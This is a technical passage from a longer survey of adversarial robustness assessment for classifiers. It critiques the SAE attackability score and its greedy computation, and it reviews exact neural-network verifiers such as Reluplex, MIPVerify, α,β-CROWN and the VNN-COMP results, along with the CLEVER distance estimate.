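A negative c means that the direction takes the score further from the threshold.

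A shorter step means a more attackable label, so SAE uses the reciprocal, 1/c. With a_j = −∇h_j(x)/h_j(x) for label j, the reciprocal is r̃·a_j. A label that flips after a step of 0.1 contributes 10, one that flips after a step of 0.5 contributes 2, and one that the direction makes safer contributes 0. The total for a direction is

A(r̃) = Σⱼ max(r̃·a_j, 0),

and SAE is the highest total over all directions of length 1.

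Each vector a_j points along the shortest route to label j's approximate boundary. Its ℓ2 length is ‖∇h_j‖/|h_j|, the reciprocal of the distance ratio that GASE uses to pick labels. Multiplying a label's score by ten changes neither a_j nor SAE.

The maximum over directions also has a simpler form. For a fixed direction, keeping only the positive terms amounts to choosing the set S of labels for which r̃·Σ a_j is largest. The order of the two choices does not matter, so we can fix S first and then find its best direction. By the definition of the dual norm, SAE equals

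the maximum over S of ‖Σ_{j∈S} a_j‖,

where the norm is the dual of the one that measures the perturbation. Under an ℓ2 budget, SAE is therefore the ordinary length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the a_j.

### Why alignment raises the score

The squared ℓ2 length of a sum of vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus 2‖a_j‖‖a_k‖cos θ for every pair, where θ is the angle between a_j and a_k. Labels therefore score higher together when their vectors point the same way than when their vectors are at right angles. The table shows this for three labels, each at a distance of 0.1 from its boundary.

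| Directions of the three vectors | SAE | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation that flips all three |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 30 | 0.1 |
| Perpendicular | 17.3 | 0.17 |
| 120° apart in a plane | 10 | None exists |

Yang and colleagues call this effect transferability, because a perturbation aimed at one label carries over to the labels aligned with it.

The relevant alignment is between the vectors a_j, which depend on the current decisions as well as the weights. Suppose two labels have the same weight vector but different thresholds, and one is on while the other is off. Lowering the shared quantity turns the first label off, and raising it turns the second on, so no perturbation flips both. Their vectors a_j point in opposite directions, and SAE handles the case correctly. However, the paper's direct measure of alignment between weight vectors uses the absolute value of the cosine, which treats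 this pair as perfectly aligned.

The paper also links alignment to a bound on a linear classifier's expected loss under attack. Let y_j be the correct answer for label j (1 or −1), w_j its weight vector, and C the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors y_j w_j. C is SAE without the division by the scores. The hinge loss adds max(0, 1 − margin) for each label, and a perturbation of length ε can raise it by at most Cε. The bound therefore grows with C, which, for weight vectors of given lengths, is largest when the vectors y_j w_j all point the same way.

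The bound also grows with the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the trained classifier reveals about its training examples. Yang and colleagues argue that alignment reduces this quantity, and therefore that learning the correlations between labels helps on clean data but makes attacks more damaging. The claim about clean data is less well supported, because the proof only gives an upper bound on the mutual information, and alignment can lower that upper bound without lowering the mutual information itself.

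SAE has no budget term because the direction r̃ always has length 1. The score measures how quickly the labels approach their boundaries per unit of distance from x. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage over GASE, since the right budget varies from case to case and an analyst may have to choose a classifier before knowing the budget.

### What SAE can prove for a linear classifier

Yang and colleagues present SAE as a way to rank classifiers and do not use it to bound the number of flipped labels. For a linear classifier, a bound nevertheless follows quickly. (This bound, the hardness proof and the counterexamples below are not in the paper, but all of them can be checked by hand.)

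A perturbation r flips label j exactly when r·a_j is at least 1. If r flips every label in a set T, adding these inequalities shows that the size of T is at most r·Σ a_j, summed over T. That is at most the norm of r times the dual norm of the sum, so

number of labels flipped ≤ ε × SAE.

A budget of 0.12 is enough to flip any one of the three perpendicular labels in the table, so checking the labels separately allows for three flips. SAE is 17.3, and 0.12 × 17.3 is about 2.1, which rules out three flips. The true maximum is 1, because flipping two of these labels takes a perturbation of length 0.14.

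The inequality guarantees an upper bound on attackability if it uses the true maximum over all subsets of labels, but not if it uses a search result that may fall below that maximum. Under an ℓ2 budget, a safe substitute is √m times the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the a_j. This value is never smaller than SAE and can be computed in polynomial time. For the labels at 120°, it is 21.2, about twice the true value of 10.

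For a neural network, the first-order approximation can be wrong in either direction, even with one label and one input. At x = 0, the score

1 − max(0, 100x − 1)

has a gradient of 0, so SAE is 0, although moving x to 0.02 brings the score down to the threshold. The score

0.5 + max(0, 0.5 − 100x)

has a gradient of −100 at x = 0, so SAE is 100 and predicts a flip at 0.01. But this score never falls below 0.5, so no attack exists at any budget. On a network, SAE is therefore a score without a guarantee.

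The result also depends on which output the analyst uses as h. Many networks compute a raw score z and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose z = 5 and its gradient has length 1. Using the raw score as h gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 5. Using the probability minus 0.5 gives 74, because the probability curve is nearly flat at z = 5. The classifier makes the same decisions in both cases, but SAE differs by a factor of about 15. Two SAE values are comparable only if they use the same kind of output and the same units for the input.

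### The remaining maximum is also NP-hard

SAE replaces the count of flipped labels with a continuous quantity, but computing it still requires choosing a subset of the labels. This is the longest vector sum problem, which is to find the subset of a given list of vectors whose sum is longest.

The problem is NP-hard by a reduction from MAX-CUT, the graph-splitting problem mentioned earlier. The reduction uses a linear classifier with one label for each node and one input for each edge, and each edge is given an arbitrary direction. In the vector a_j, the entry for an edge is 1 if the edge leaves node j, −1 if it enters node j, and 0 otherwise. The scores h_j(x) = 1 − a_j·x, evaluated at x = 0, produce exactly these vectors.

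In the sum of the vectors for a set S of nodes, an edge with both ends in S contributes 1 − 1 = 0, and an edge with only one end in S contributes 1 or −1. The squared ℓ2 length of the sum is therefore the number of edges between S and the rest of the graph, and the square of SAE is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, the vectors are (1, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The longest sum has length √2, and the largest cut has two edges.

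The same construction works under an ℓ∞ budget, where the dual norm is the sum of the absolute entries and again gives the number of edges in the cut. Under an ℓ1 budget the problem is easy because the dual norm is the largest absolute entry. The solution is to sum the positive and negative entries separately in each coordinate and take the largest total in absolute value.

Froese and colleagues include the longest vector sum problem in their results on ReLU networks. The function A is a network with one hidden layer, and SAE is its Lipschitz constant. A is convex because its output weights are all positive. Froese and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant of a convex network can be computed in polynomial time. They also report that several groups showed in 2026 that the ℓ2 problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by the number of inputs. A fixed-parameter algorithm for the exact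 answer is therefore unlikely, although good approximations are possible in few dimensions.

For budgets in norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ2, approximating SAE within any constant factor is NP-hard. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) shows this for a version in which each vector gets a plus or minus sign and the goal is to find the greatest length of the sum, measured in a norm above ℓ2. The result carries over to SAE if each vector v gets two labels, one with v and one with −v, because choosing labels then amounts to choosing signs.

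These results matter less when there are few labels. With 20 labels there are 1,048,576 subsets, and given the inner products between the a_j, updating the length from one subset to the next takes about 20 multiplications, so a computer can find the exact SAE for an input in well under a second. An exact count would need a convex program for each subset. The datasets in the paper have 16, 17 and 20 labels, so computing the exact SAE was feasible there, but a dataset with 80 labels has about 10²⁴ subsets.

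### Where the greedy search fails

Yang and colleagues compute SAE greedily. Their algorithm starts with an empty set, repeatedly adds the label that makes the vector sum longest, and stops when every addition would shorten it. (As printed, the algorithm compares the vectors themselves instead of their lengths.) They justify the greedy method by claiming that the objective is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a given label shrinks as the set grows.

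The claim is false. Take three labels with vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 1).

| Set before adding b | Length before | Length after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| {a, c} | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0.82 |

The gain doubles even though the set has grown, because b and c point the same way. The alignment that SAE is meant to detect therefore breaks submodularity. Yang and colleagues again cite the result by Elenberg and colleagues as support, but that result covers only weak submodularity.

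Greedy search can also stop well below the maximum. With the vectors (1.1, 0), (−1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), it takes the longest, (1.1, 0), first. Adding either of the others would shorten the sum to 0.32, so the search stops and returns 1.1. The other two vectors add up to (−2, 0), so the true SAE is 2.

The error can be much larger. If one label has the vector (1.1, 0) and nineteen others have (−1, 0), greedy search still returns 1.1, while the true value is 19. Running the search once from every label and keeping the best result fixes both examples and takes at most m times as much computation, but it does not guarantee the right answer in general.

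Such errors make a classifier look less attackable than it is. They can also change how classifiers rank, since greedy search may find the maximum for one classifier and miss it for another.

### When the score and the count disagree

One label very close to its boundary can add more to a direction's total than several labels that are further away, so the total is not in general proportional to the number of labels that the perturbation flips, as Yang and colleagues say it is. Suppose classifier P has one label at a distance of 0.01 and no other label within reach, while classifier Q has five labels at a distance of 0.1, all with the same weight vector.

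| Classifier | SAE | Labels flipped at ε = 0.05 | Labels flipped at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 50 | 0 | 5 |

SAE rates P twice as attackable as Q. That order is right at a budget of 0.05 but wrong at 0.1. Any formula whose score does not depend on the budget will be wrong at one of these budgets, because it orders P and Q the same way at both.

Small distances also make averages unreliable. An input with one label at a distance of a millionth has an SAE of at least a million, which adds at least 1,000 to the average over 1,000 test inputs. If distances just above zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, the expected value of 1/distance is infinite and the test-set average does not settle as inputs are added, so a median is safer. An analyst who knows the budget ε can also replace every distance below ε with ε, which makes a ranking less sensitive to tiny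 distances. At a budget of 0.1, this reduces the score of P to 10 and leaves the score of Q at 50. But the capped score no longer gives an upper bound on the count, even for a linear classifier. Two labels with perpendicular vectors, each at a distance of 0.01, both flip at a budget of 0.1, but the capped vectors give only 0.1 × 14.1, or 1.4, which is less than the true count of two.

### The validation against GASE

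Yang and colleagues tested SAE by training five classifiers on each of three datasets, with increasing penalties on the nuclear norm of the weights. They then compared SAE with the average number of flipped labels according to GASE. The budgets were 0.5 for Creepware, 10 for VOC2012 and 2 for Planet. Each row below runs from no penalty to the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Measure | None | Weakest | Second | Third | Strongest |
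|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | GASE | 13.5 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Creepware | SAE | 31.5 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| VOC2012 | GASE | 10.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| VOC2012 | SAE | 157.6 | 127.3 | 77.6 | 69.1 | 61.0 |
| Planet | GASE | 13.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Planet | SAE | 267.1 | 221.5 | 186.3 | 158.2 | 102.0 |

The two measures rank the five classifiers in the same order on every dataset, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1. The paper reports a p-value of 0, but five items have 120 possible orders, so the exact two-sided value is 2/120, or about 0.017.

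Even the corrected value overstates the evidence. Both measures fall steadily as the penalty increases, and any quantity that did the same would also have a rank correlation of 1 with GASE. A harder test would compare classifiers with different architectures or training methods, where no single setting controls both measures.

GASE and SAE agree much less on the sizes of the changes than on the order. Between the last two VOC2012 classifiers, GASE falls by 42% and SAE by 12%. GASE also only estimates the true count, and it picks labels using the same first-order distances as SAE, so an error in those distances could affect both.

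The Creepware classifiers are linear, so the inequality derived earlier applies to them. At the weakest penalty, ε × SAE is 0.5 × 19.2 = 9.6, but the GASE estimate is 11.4 flipped labels. If both figures are averages over the same inputs, they cannot both be exact. Part of the difference may come from labels that were wrong before the attack and from GASE counting one label too many when it stops. The greedy search used to estimate SAE may also have missed the longest sum. Creepware has only 16 labels, so computing SAE exactly would show how much of the difference comes from that search.

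### SAE as a training penalty

Yang and colleagues also add a modified SAE to the training loss, a method they call ARM-SAE. They replace each vector a_j with

−y_j ∇h_j(x) / max(e^(y_j h_j(x)), α),

where α is 0.01, and penalise the longest sum of a subset of these vectors. The change is necessary because the original SAE assumes that every label is right. For a label that is already wrong, a_j points towards the correct answer, so penalising it could make the mistake harder to fix.

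The table shows the factor that multiplies the gradient's length in each version.

| Margin y_j h_j | Factor in SAE | Factor in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| −1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| −5 | 0.2 | 100 |

The penalty stays finite at the boundary and is largest for confident mistakes. But unlike SAE, it depends on the scale of the scores. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a margin of 5, the penalty is 5e⁻⁵, or about 0.034. Doubling the weights and the bias reduces it to about 0.0005 without moving the decision boundary. Training can therefore lower the penalty on correctly classified examples just by making the classifier more confident.

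The comparison included an ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the weights, the nuclear-norm penalty and two simpler variants of ARM-SAE. ARM-Single penalises each label's gradient separately, and ARM-Primal penalises C, using only the last layer's weights. These are the micro F1 scores under attack at the smaller of the two budgets tested on each dataset:

| Dataset | ε | No penalty | ℓ2 | Nuclear norm | ARM-Single | ARM-Primal | ARM-SAE |
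|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| VOC2012 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Planet | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Across both budgets and both kinds of F1, ARM-SAE had the highest score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was macro F1 on Creepware at a budget of 0.05, where it scored 0.42 and both the nuclear norm and ARM-Primal scored 0.43. Its advantage over ARM-Single suggests that penalising the labels jointly helps. None of the methods gave much protection at larger budgets. On Planet at ε = 1, ARM-SAE raised micro F1 from 0.06 to only 0.13.

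The gain on Creepware came at a considerable cost on clean data:

| Penalty strength λ | Average alignment | Clean micro F1 | Clean macro F1 | Micro F1 under attack | Macro F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

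Micro F1 falls only from 0.76 to 0.70, but macro F1 falls from 0.66 to 0.46, so performance probably drops most on the rarer labels. For stalkerware, a rare label may be the one that matters. At λ = 10⁻⁵, ARM-SAE and the nuclear norm have about the same micro F1 under attack (0.44 and 0.45), but the paper does not give clean scores for the competing penalties in this comparison, so we can't tell which method better balances clean performance against performance under attack.

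The average alignment in the table is the mean absolute cosine between weight vectors, including each vector with itself. With 16 labels, those self-comparisons contribute 0.06 to the average. When they are excluded, the penalty reduces the average alignment from about 0.18 to 0.06. But the penalty also acts on the size of the gradients, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The nuclear-norm results make it doubtful that alignment is the main cause. The penalty favours low rank, and in a matrix of rank R the average absolute cosine is at least 1/R. Reducing the rank to 4 therefore forces this average to at least 0.25, which is higher than in the unpenalised Creepware classifier. Yet stronger nuclear-norm penalties lowered both SAE and the GASE count. Smaller weights relative to the margins could explain why both penalties help.

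### Could the penalty hide attacks?

ARM-SAE rewards small gradients at the training inputs, and the attacks that test it follow gradients. A search may therefore fail even though an attack exists, which is called gradient masking. For example, the earlier score 1 − max(0, 100x − 1) has zero gradient and zero penalty at x = 0. A search that starts there never moves, but an attack exists at x = 0.02. GASE cannot rank such a label either, because its ratio would divide by zero.

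This mechanism cannot operate on Creepware, where the classifier is linear and has the same gradient everywhere, so the improvement there is more credible. However, Yang and colleagues did not limit the range of the Creepware features, which come from app descriptions and records of the phone services each app uses, so the attack may change them in ways that no real app could match.

Masking remains possible for the two image networks. Larger budgets do more damage, which is some evidence against masking. On VOC2012, the micro F1 of ARM-SAE falls from 0.61 at ε = 0.1 to 0.30 at ε = 1. But a partly masked classifier could show the same pattern. Either gradient-free attacks or attacks transferred from an unpenalised network would be a better check, but the paper reports neither. Random starting points would also help, since the gradient is useful beyond the flat region in the example.

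### How later work has used SAE

Later papers cite SAE more often than they test it, and independent tests of its rankings are hard to find. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, Van Thiel describes SAE and GASE as exact estimators, though neither is exact, and develops his own attacks. In *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) mention the two measures as a framework for assessing attackability but study a different kind of attack.

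Van Thiel later found that labels with scores closer to the threshold are usually easier to flip, which supports dividing by the score in the estimator. For labels that are initially off, the correlation between confidence and ease of flipping was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three combinations of network and dataset. It was close to zero for the fourth, because that network gave nearly all absent labels very low confidence.

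His main result is that, within a limited budget, concentrating an attack on a well-chosen subset of labels produced up to 131% more flips than pushing all of them at once. An attack on all 80 labels of an image left 14 with confidences between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the 0.5 threshold, so the effort put into those 14 flipped nothing. The best subset size depended on the classifier. SAE also selects a subset, but it selects the same one for a given input whether the budget allows two flips or twenty.

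Other work supports the emphasis on alignment. Ma, Zheng and colleagues, in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, use correlations between labels to look for smaller successful perturbations. Mahmood and Elhamifar show that the same correlations hinder a selective attacker. When they tried to change some labels while holding the rest fixed, the gradients for the two goals often pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their attack removes the part of the perturbation that would affect the other labels to first order. A classifier with high alignment, and therefore a high SAE, can thus be more resistant to an attacker like the stalkerware maker, who wants to hide one label and keep another.

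A defender who needs a guarantee has to use a different kind of method. *MultiGuard* (2022) certifies that the predicted labels will include at least a certain number of an input's true labels under any perturbation within the budget.

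## Checking a surrogate against exact solvers

A surrogate's error can be measured by comparing it with an exact solver on networks small enough for the solver to finish. Exact solvers for ReLU networks search over the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, and fixing a pattern leaves only a linear program to solve. The number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so a practical solver has to skip most of them.

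### Splitting as late as possible

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, postpones deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time.

Suppose a network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x lies between 0 and 1, and a solver must decide whether the output can reach 0.5. All variables start at 0. The solver raises the output to 0.5 and raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to match. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every constraint holds, so the solver can answer yes without splitting any ReLU into cases.

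Reluplex splits the problem in two if it has to repair the same ReLU five times. One half assumes the ReLU is active and the other assumes it is inactive. Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, and a ReLU whose input range no longer crosses 0 doesn't need to be split. In the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, splitting about 10% of them often settled all the others.

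General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave six solvers eight simple questions about these networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within a second or so and ran out of time on the other five. Judging by its logs, it timed out on exactly the questions where it needed case splits.

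### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach gives each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input v between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and output z, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ v − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints give z = v. If a = 0, the first and third give z = 0. All the constraints are linear, except that a must be a whole number, so this is a mixed-integer linear program.

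Solvers for such programs begin by letting the variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the constraints into the triangle relaxation. They then split on variables that come out fractional. Looser ranges l and u make the triangle larger, which usually leads to more splits and a slower solve but doesn't change the final answer.

Tjeng and colleagues built the solver MIPVerify on this approach and used it in 2019 to find attacks that gradient search had missed. MIPVerify can also find the nearest attack to an input, so it gives exact distances as well as yes/no answers.

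### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines splitting with the convex bounds described earlier:

1. Compute a lower bound on the score over the current region. If it is positive, no attack exists there, and the region needs no further work.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising point, such as the one where the relaxation is lowest. If the output changes, that point is an attack and the search ends.
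3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat both steps on each half.

Suppose two separate neurons both compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and the score is 0.3 − z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are their outputs. The outputs cancel, so the score is always 0.3. The triangle relaxation treats the neurons separately, so at x = 0 it allows z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.2. Running the network at x = 0 gives 0.3, so that point is not an attack, and the solver has to split.

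| Range of x | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

With the triangle relaxation, splitting once at x = 0 makes the relaxed bound equal the exact value. Both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x when it is positive, and the bound on each half is exactly 0.3.

Interval bounds fail on the right half because they still allow z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 together, so they need narrower pieces. On a piece of width 0.25, the bound is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so four pieces are enough to cover the right half.

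Splitting inputs like this works when there are few of them. Cutting each of five inputs into four makes 1,024 boxes, but cutting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image into four makes about 10⁴⁷². If the solver splits ReLUs instead, the number of pieces depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. Some solvers, such as PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, split inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

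With triangle bounds, the search always ends, because the relaxation is exact once every ReLU has a fixed state. But each level of splits can double the number of regions, and thirty levels without early stopping would produce about a billion. A tighter bound takes longer to compute for each region but lets the solver discard regions sooner.

### What exact answers cost in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one of the aircraft networks at five ℓ∞ budgets. These are the results for two of the inputs:

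| Budget | First input | Fifth input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Robust, 57 s | Robust, 6 s |
| 0.025 | Robust, 609 s | Robust, 221 s |
| 0.05 | Attack found, 24 s | Robust, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | Attack found, 239 s | Robust, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | Attack found, 135 s | Robust, 14,560 s |

For the fifth input, a tenfold increase in the budget made the proof take about 2,400 times as long. Most ReLUs keep the same state throughout a small ball, but more of them can switch in a larger one. For the first input, the distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and the slowest answer was the proof at 0.025. The search can stop as soon as it finds an attack, but a proof has to rule one out in every region.

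Even in its slow proofs, Reluplex avoided nearly all of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable cases. It proved one safety property on 41 of 45 networks, with an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per proof. It ran out of time on the other four.

An exact solver can check regions on separate machines. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether any of a network's scores could change by a given amount within a budget of 0.018. Proving that none could change by 0.03 took 38,161 seconds on one machine and 9,145 on five. For a change of 0.02 on the same input, finding a violation took 7,548 seconds on one machine and 785 on five. This second speedup is more than fivefold, probably because the search stops as soon as any machine finds a violation.

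### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

Developers compare solvers at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each question consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an edition with eight teams and 25 sets of questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets of questions, 24 of them in the regular track.

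The networks in 2026 ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The average time limit per question ranged from 20 seconds in one set to an hour in another. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. These are its results on four of the sets:

| Set | Networks | Average time limit | Counterexamples | Proofs | Undecided |
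|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLUs | 116 s | 47 | 139 | 0 |
| CORA images | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 30 s | 127 | 25 | 28 (16%) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 100 s | 33 | 127 | 40 (20%) |
| Certified training | Convolutional, trained for certification | 360 s | 11 | 27 | 22 (37%) |

Three tools solved all 186 problems about the aircraft networks, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve. Some of that improvement comes from faster hardware.

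α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the whole regular track, or about 94%. (The published tables disagree slightly about the number of sets, so this share is approximate.) This share is weak evidence of how many inputs to a typical network a solver could settle. Nearly a third of the questions concern text classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. For CIFAR-100, by contrast, the team that proposed the questions had removed every image that basic CROWN bounds could certify.

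SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much can be decided without splitting. It runs projected gradient descent (PGD), then tries to certify the input with CROWN bounds, and stops if both fail. On the aircraft networks, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples and 54 of the 139 proofs, leaving half the questions undecided. Exact solvers found the 9 counterexamples that its gradient search missed.

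On the other three sets in the table, the same search found 170 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 171. Some of the undecided questions may also have counterexamples, but the search was clearly not the main weakness there. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 or certified-training sets, where α,β-CROWN produced 154 proofs.

### When undecided inputs change the ranking

The certified-training questions come from a larger experiment that tested 10,000 images on each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, and those timeouts alone took nearly 35 days of computation.

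For two of the networks, trained for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the undecided images make it impossible to tell which is more robust:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But if most of the undecided images are robust, the wide network could be better.

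Solving time also depends on how a network is written. The competition includes networks that a tool called ReluSplitter has rewritten to make them harder to verify without changing what they compute. Suppose a ReLU always receives a value v between 1 and 3. It is stable and simply outputs v. The expression

2 + max(0, v − 2) − max(0, 2 − v)

also equals v but contains two unstable ReLUs. A timeout therefore does not show that an input is close to the decision boundary.

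### Mistakes by exact solvers

Exact solvers can still give wrong answers if their code has bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, along with 58 from another solver and one from α,β-CROWN. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

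Anyone can check an "attackable" answer by running the network on the proposed counterexample, but a wrong "robust" answer is exposed only if someone finds an attack. Some of the questions therefore have answers that the proposers already know. One set encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks with one hidden layer. With v variables and c clauses, each network has c + 2v hidden units, the same number as the satisfiability network built earlier. Another set contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for gradient search to find.

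Rounding can also lead to conflicting results. Many solvers use real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which can give a different answer close to the decision boundary. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one solver could prove a property while another refuted it, and both results would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment and required its input to lie exactly within the allowed set.

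An analyst who judges a surrogate against exact answers should therefore rerun every attack on the deployed network and check a sample of the proofs with a second solver.

### How close attacks come to the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi compared gradient-based attacks with exact distances on small networks. They trained three architectures in three ways on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, giving 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. On about 2,250 test images per dataset, they ran six attacks (including PGD and the single-step method FGSM) and also tried uniform random noise. They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image and used MIPVerify to find the true ℓ∞ distance. The whole process took about 45,000 processor-core hours. They published the attacks as the UG100 dataset.

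| Measure (average over nine networks) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of the attack distance over the exact distance | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Images where the two differ by less than 1/255 | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| R² between the two distances | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| Results excluded because the solver did not prove its answer optimal | 12.0% | 16.3% |

R² measures how much of the variation in one distance is explained by a linear function of the other. A value of 0.99 means the attacks overshoot by a predictable amount, so an analyst can correct for most of the error. The corrected distance is an estimate and no longer proves that an attack of that size exists.

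These errors would rarely change a yes/no answer. If attacks always overshot by 4%, at a budget of 0.1 they would miss only inputs whose true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1. But the overshoot varies, and it was at least 1/255 (about 0.004) for a fifth of the MNIST results.

More computation made little difference. A faster version of the same attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer and had an average excess of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The choice of attacks mattered more. Leaving out FGSM and random noise changed almost nothing. The best set of three attacks kept an R² of 0.988 on MNIST but fell to 0.935 on CIFAR-10 with the slower settings.

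In the earlier results on convex relaxations, PGD's distances on MNIST were up to five times the certified ones. If attacks on small image networks overshoot the exact minimum distance by only a few per cent, most of that gap probably comes from loose certificates.

The same accuracy may not hold elsewhere, for several reasons. The excluded results were the hardest for the exact solver, and attacks may do worse on those too. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak, with a clean accuracy of 32% to 56%. None of the networks used a defence designed to hide gradients. On the aircraft networks, whose questions often cover wide ranges of inputs instead of a small ball around one image, the simple gradient search missed almost a fifth of the known counterexamples.

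### CLEVER and the gradients it samples

CLEVER, a score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the distance to the decision boundary without running an attack or a solver. It relies on the Lipschitz bound described earlier, which divides the margin by the steepest slope the margin can have. Since that slope is NP-hard to compute, CLEVER estimates it from samples:

1. Choose a ball around the input and draw many random points in it, in batches.
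2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin and its dual norm, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. This is a statistical model of how the largest values in repeated samples behave, and it gives an estimate of the largest slope anywhere in the ball.
4. Divide the margin by that slope. If the result is larger than the radius of the ball, report the radius instead.

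The result would be a certificate if step 3 used the true maximum slope, but with an estimate it is a score without a guarantee, because the samples can easily miss a small steep region. For example, a dip in the score that takes up a hundredth of the range in each of five coordinates fills one ten-billionth of the box, and a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it.

Ian Goodfellow showed in 2018 that gradient masking also makes CLEVER overestimate the distance. For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) has a score of 5 at x = (1, 0.5), and the dual norm of its gradient under an ℓ∞ budget is 7, so CLEVER correctly returns 5/7, or about 0.71. If a defender rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1, as in the earlier example of masking, the gradient is 0 at practically every sampled point. The estimated slope is then 0, and CLEVER returns the radius of the sampling ball,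 however large. With a radius of 5, it returns 5, although the true distance after rounding is 0.75.

CLEVER's developers replied later that year by computing the score with gradients from a smooth approximation, the remedy that Athalye and colleagues use against masking. In this example, treating the rounding as if it left the input unchanged brings the estimate back to 0.71, just below the true distance. But the analyst has to know that the gradients are misleading and find a suitable approximation. Goodfellow's broader objection still applies, because an estimate of a lower bound can be higher than the true distance.

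### A procedure for an assessment

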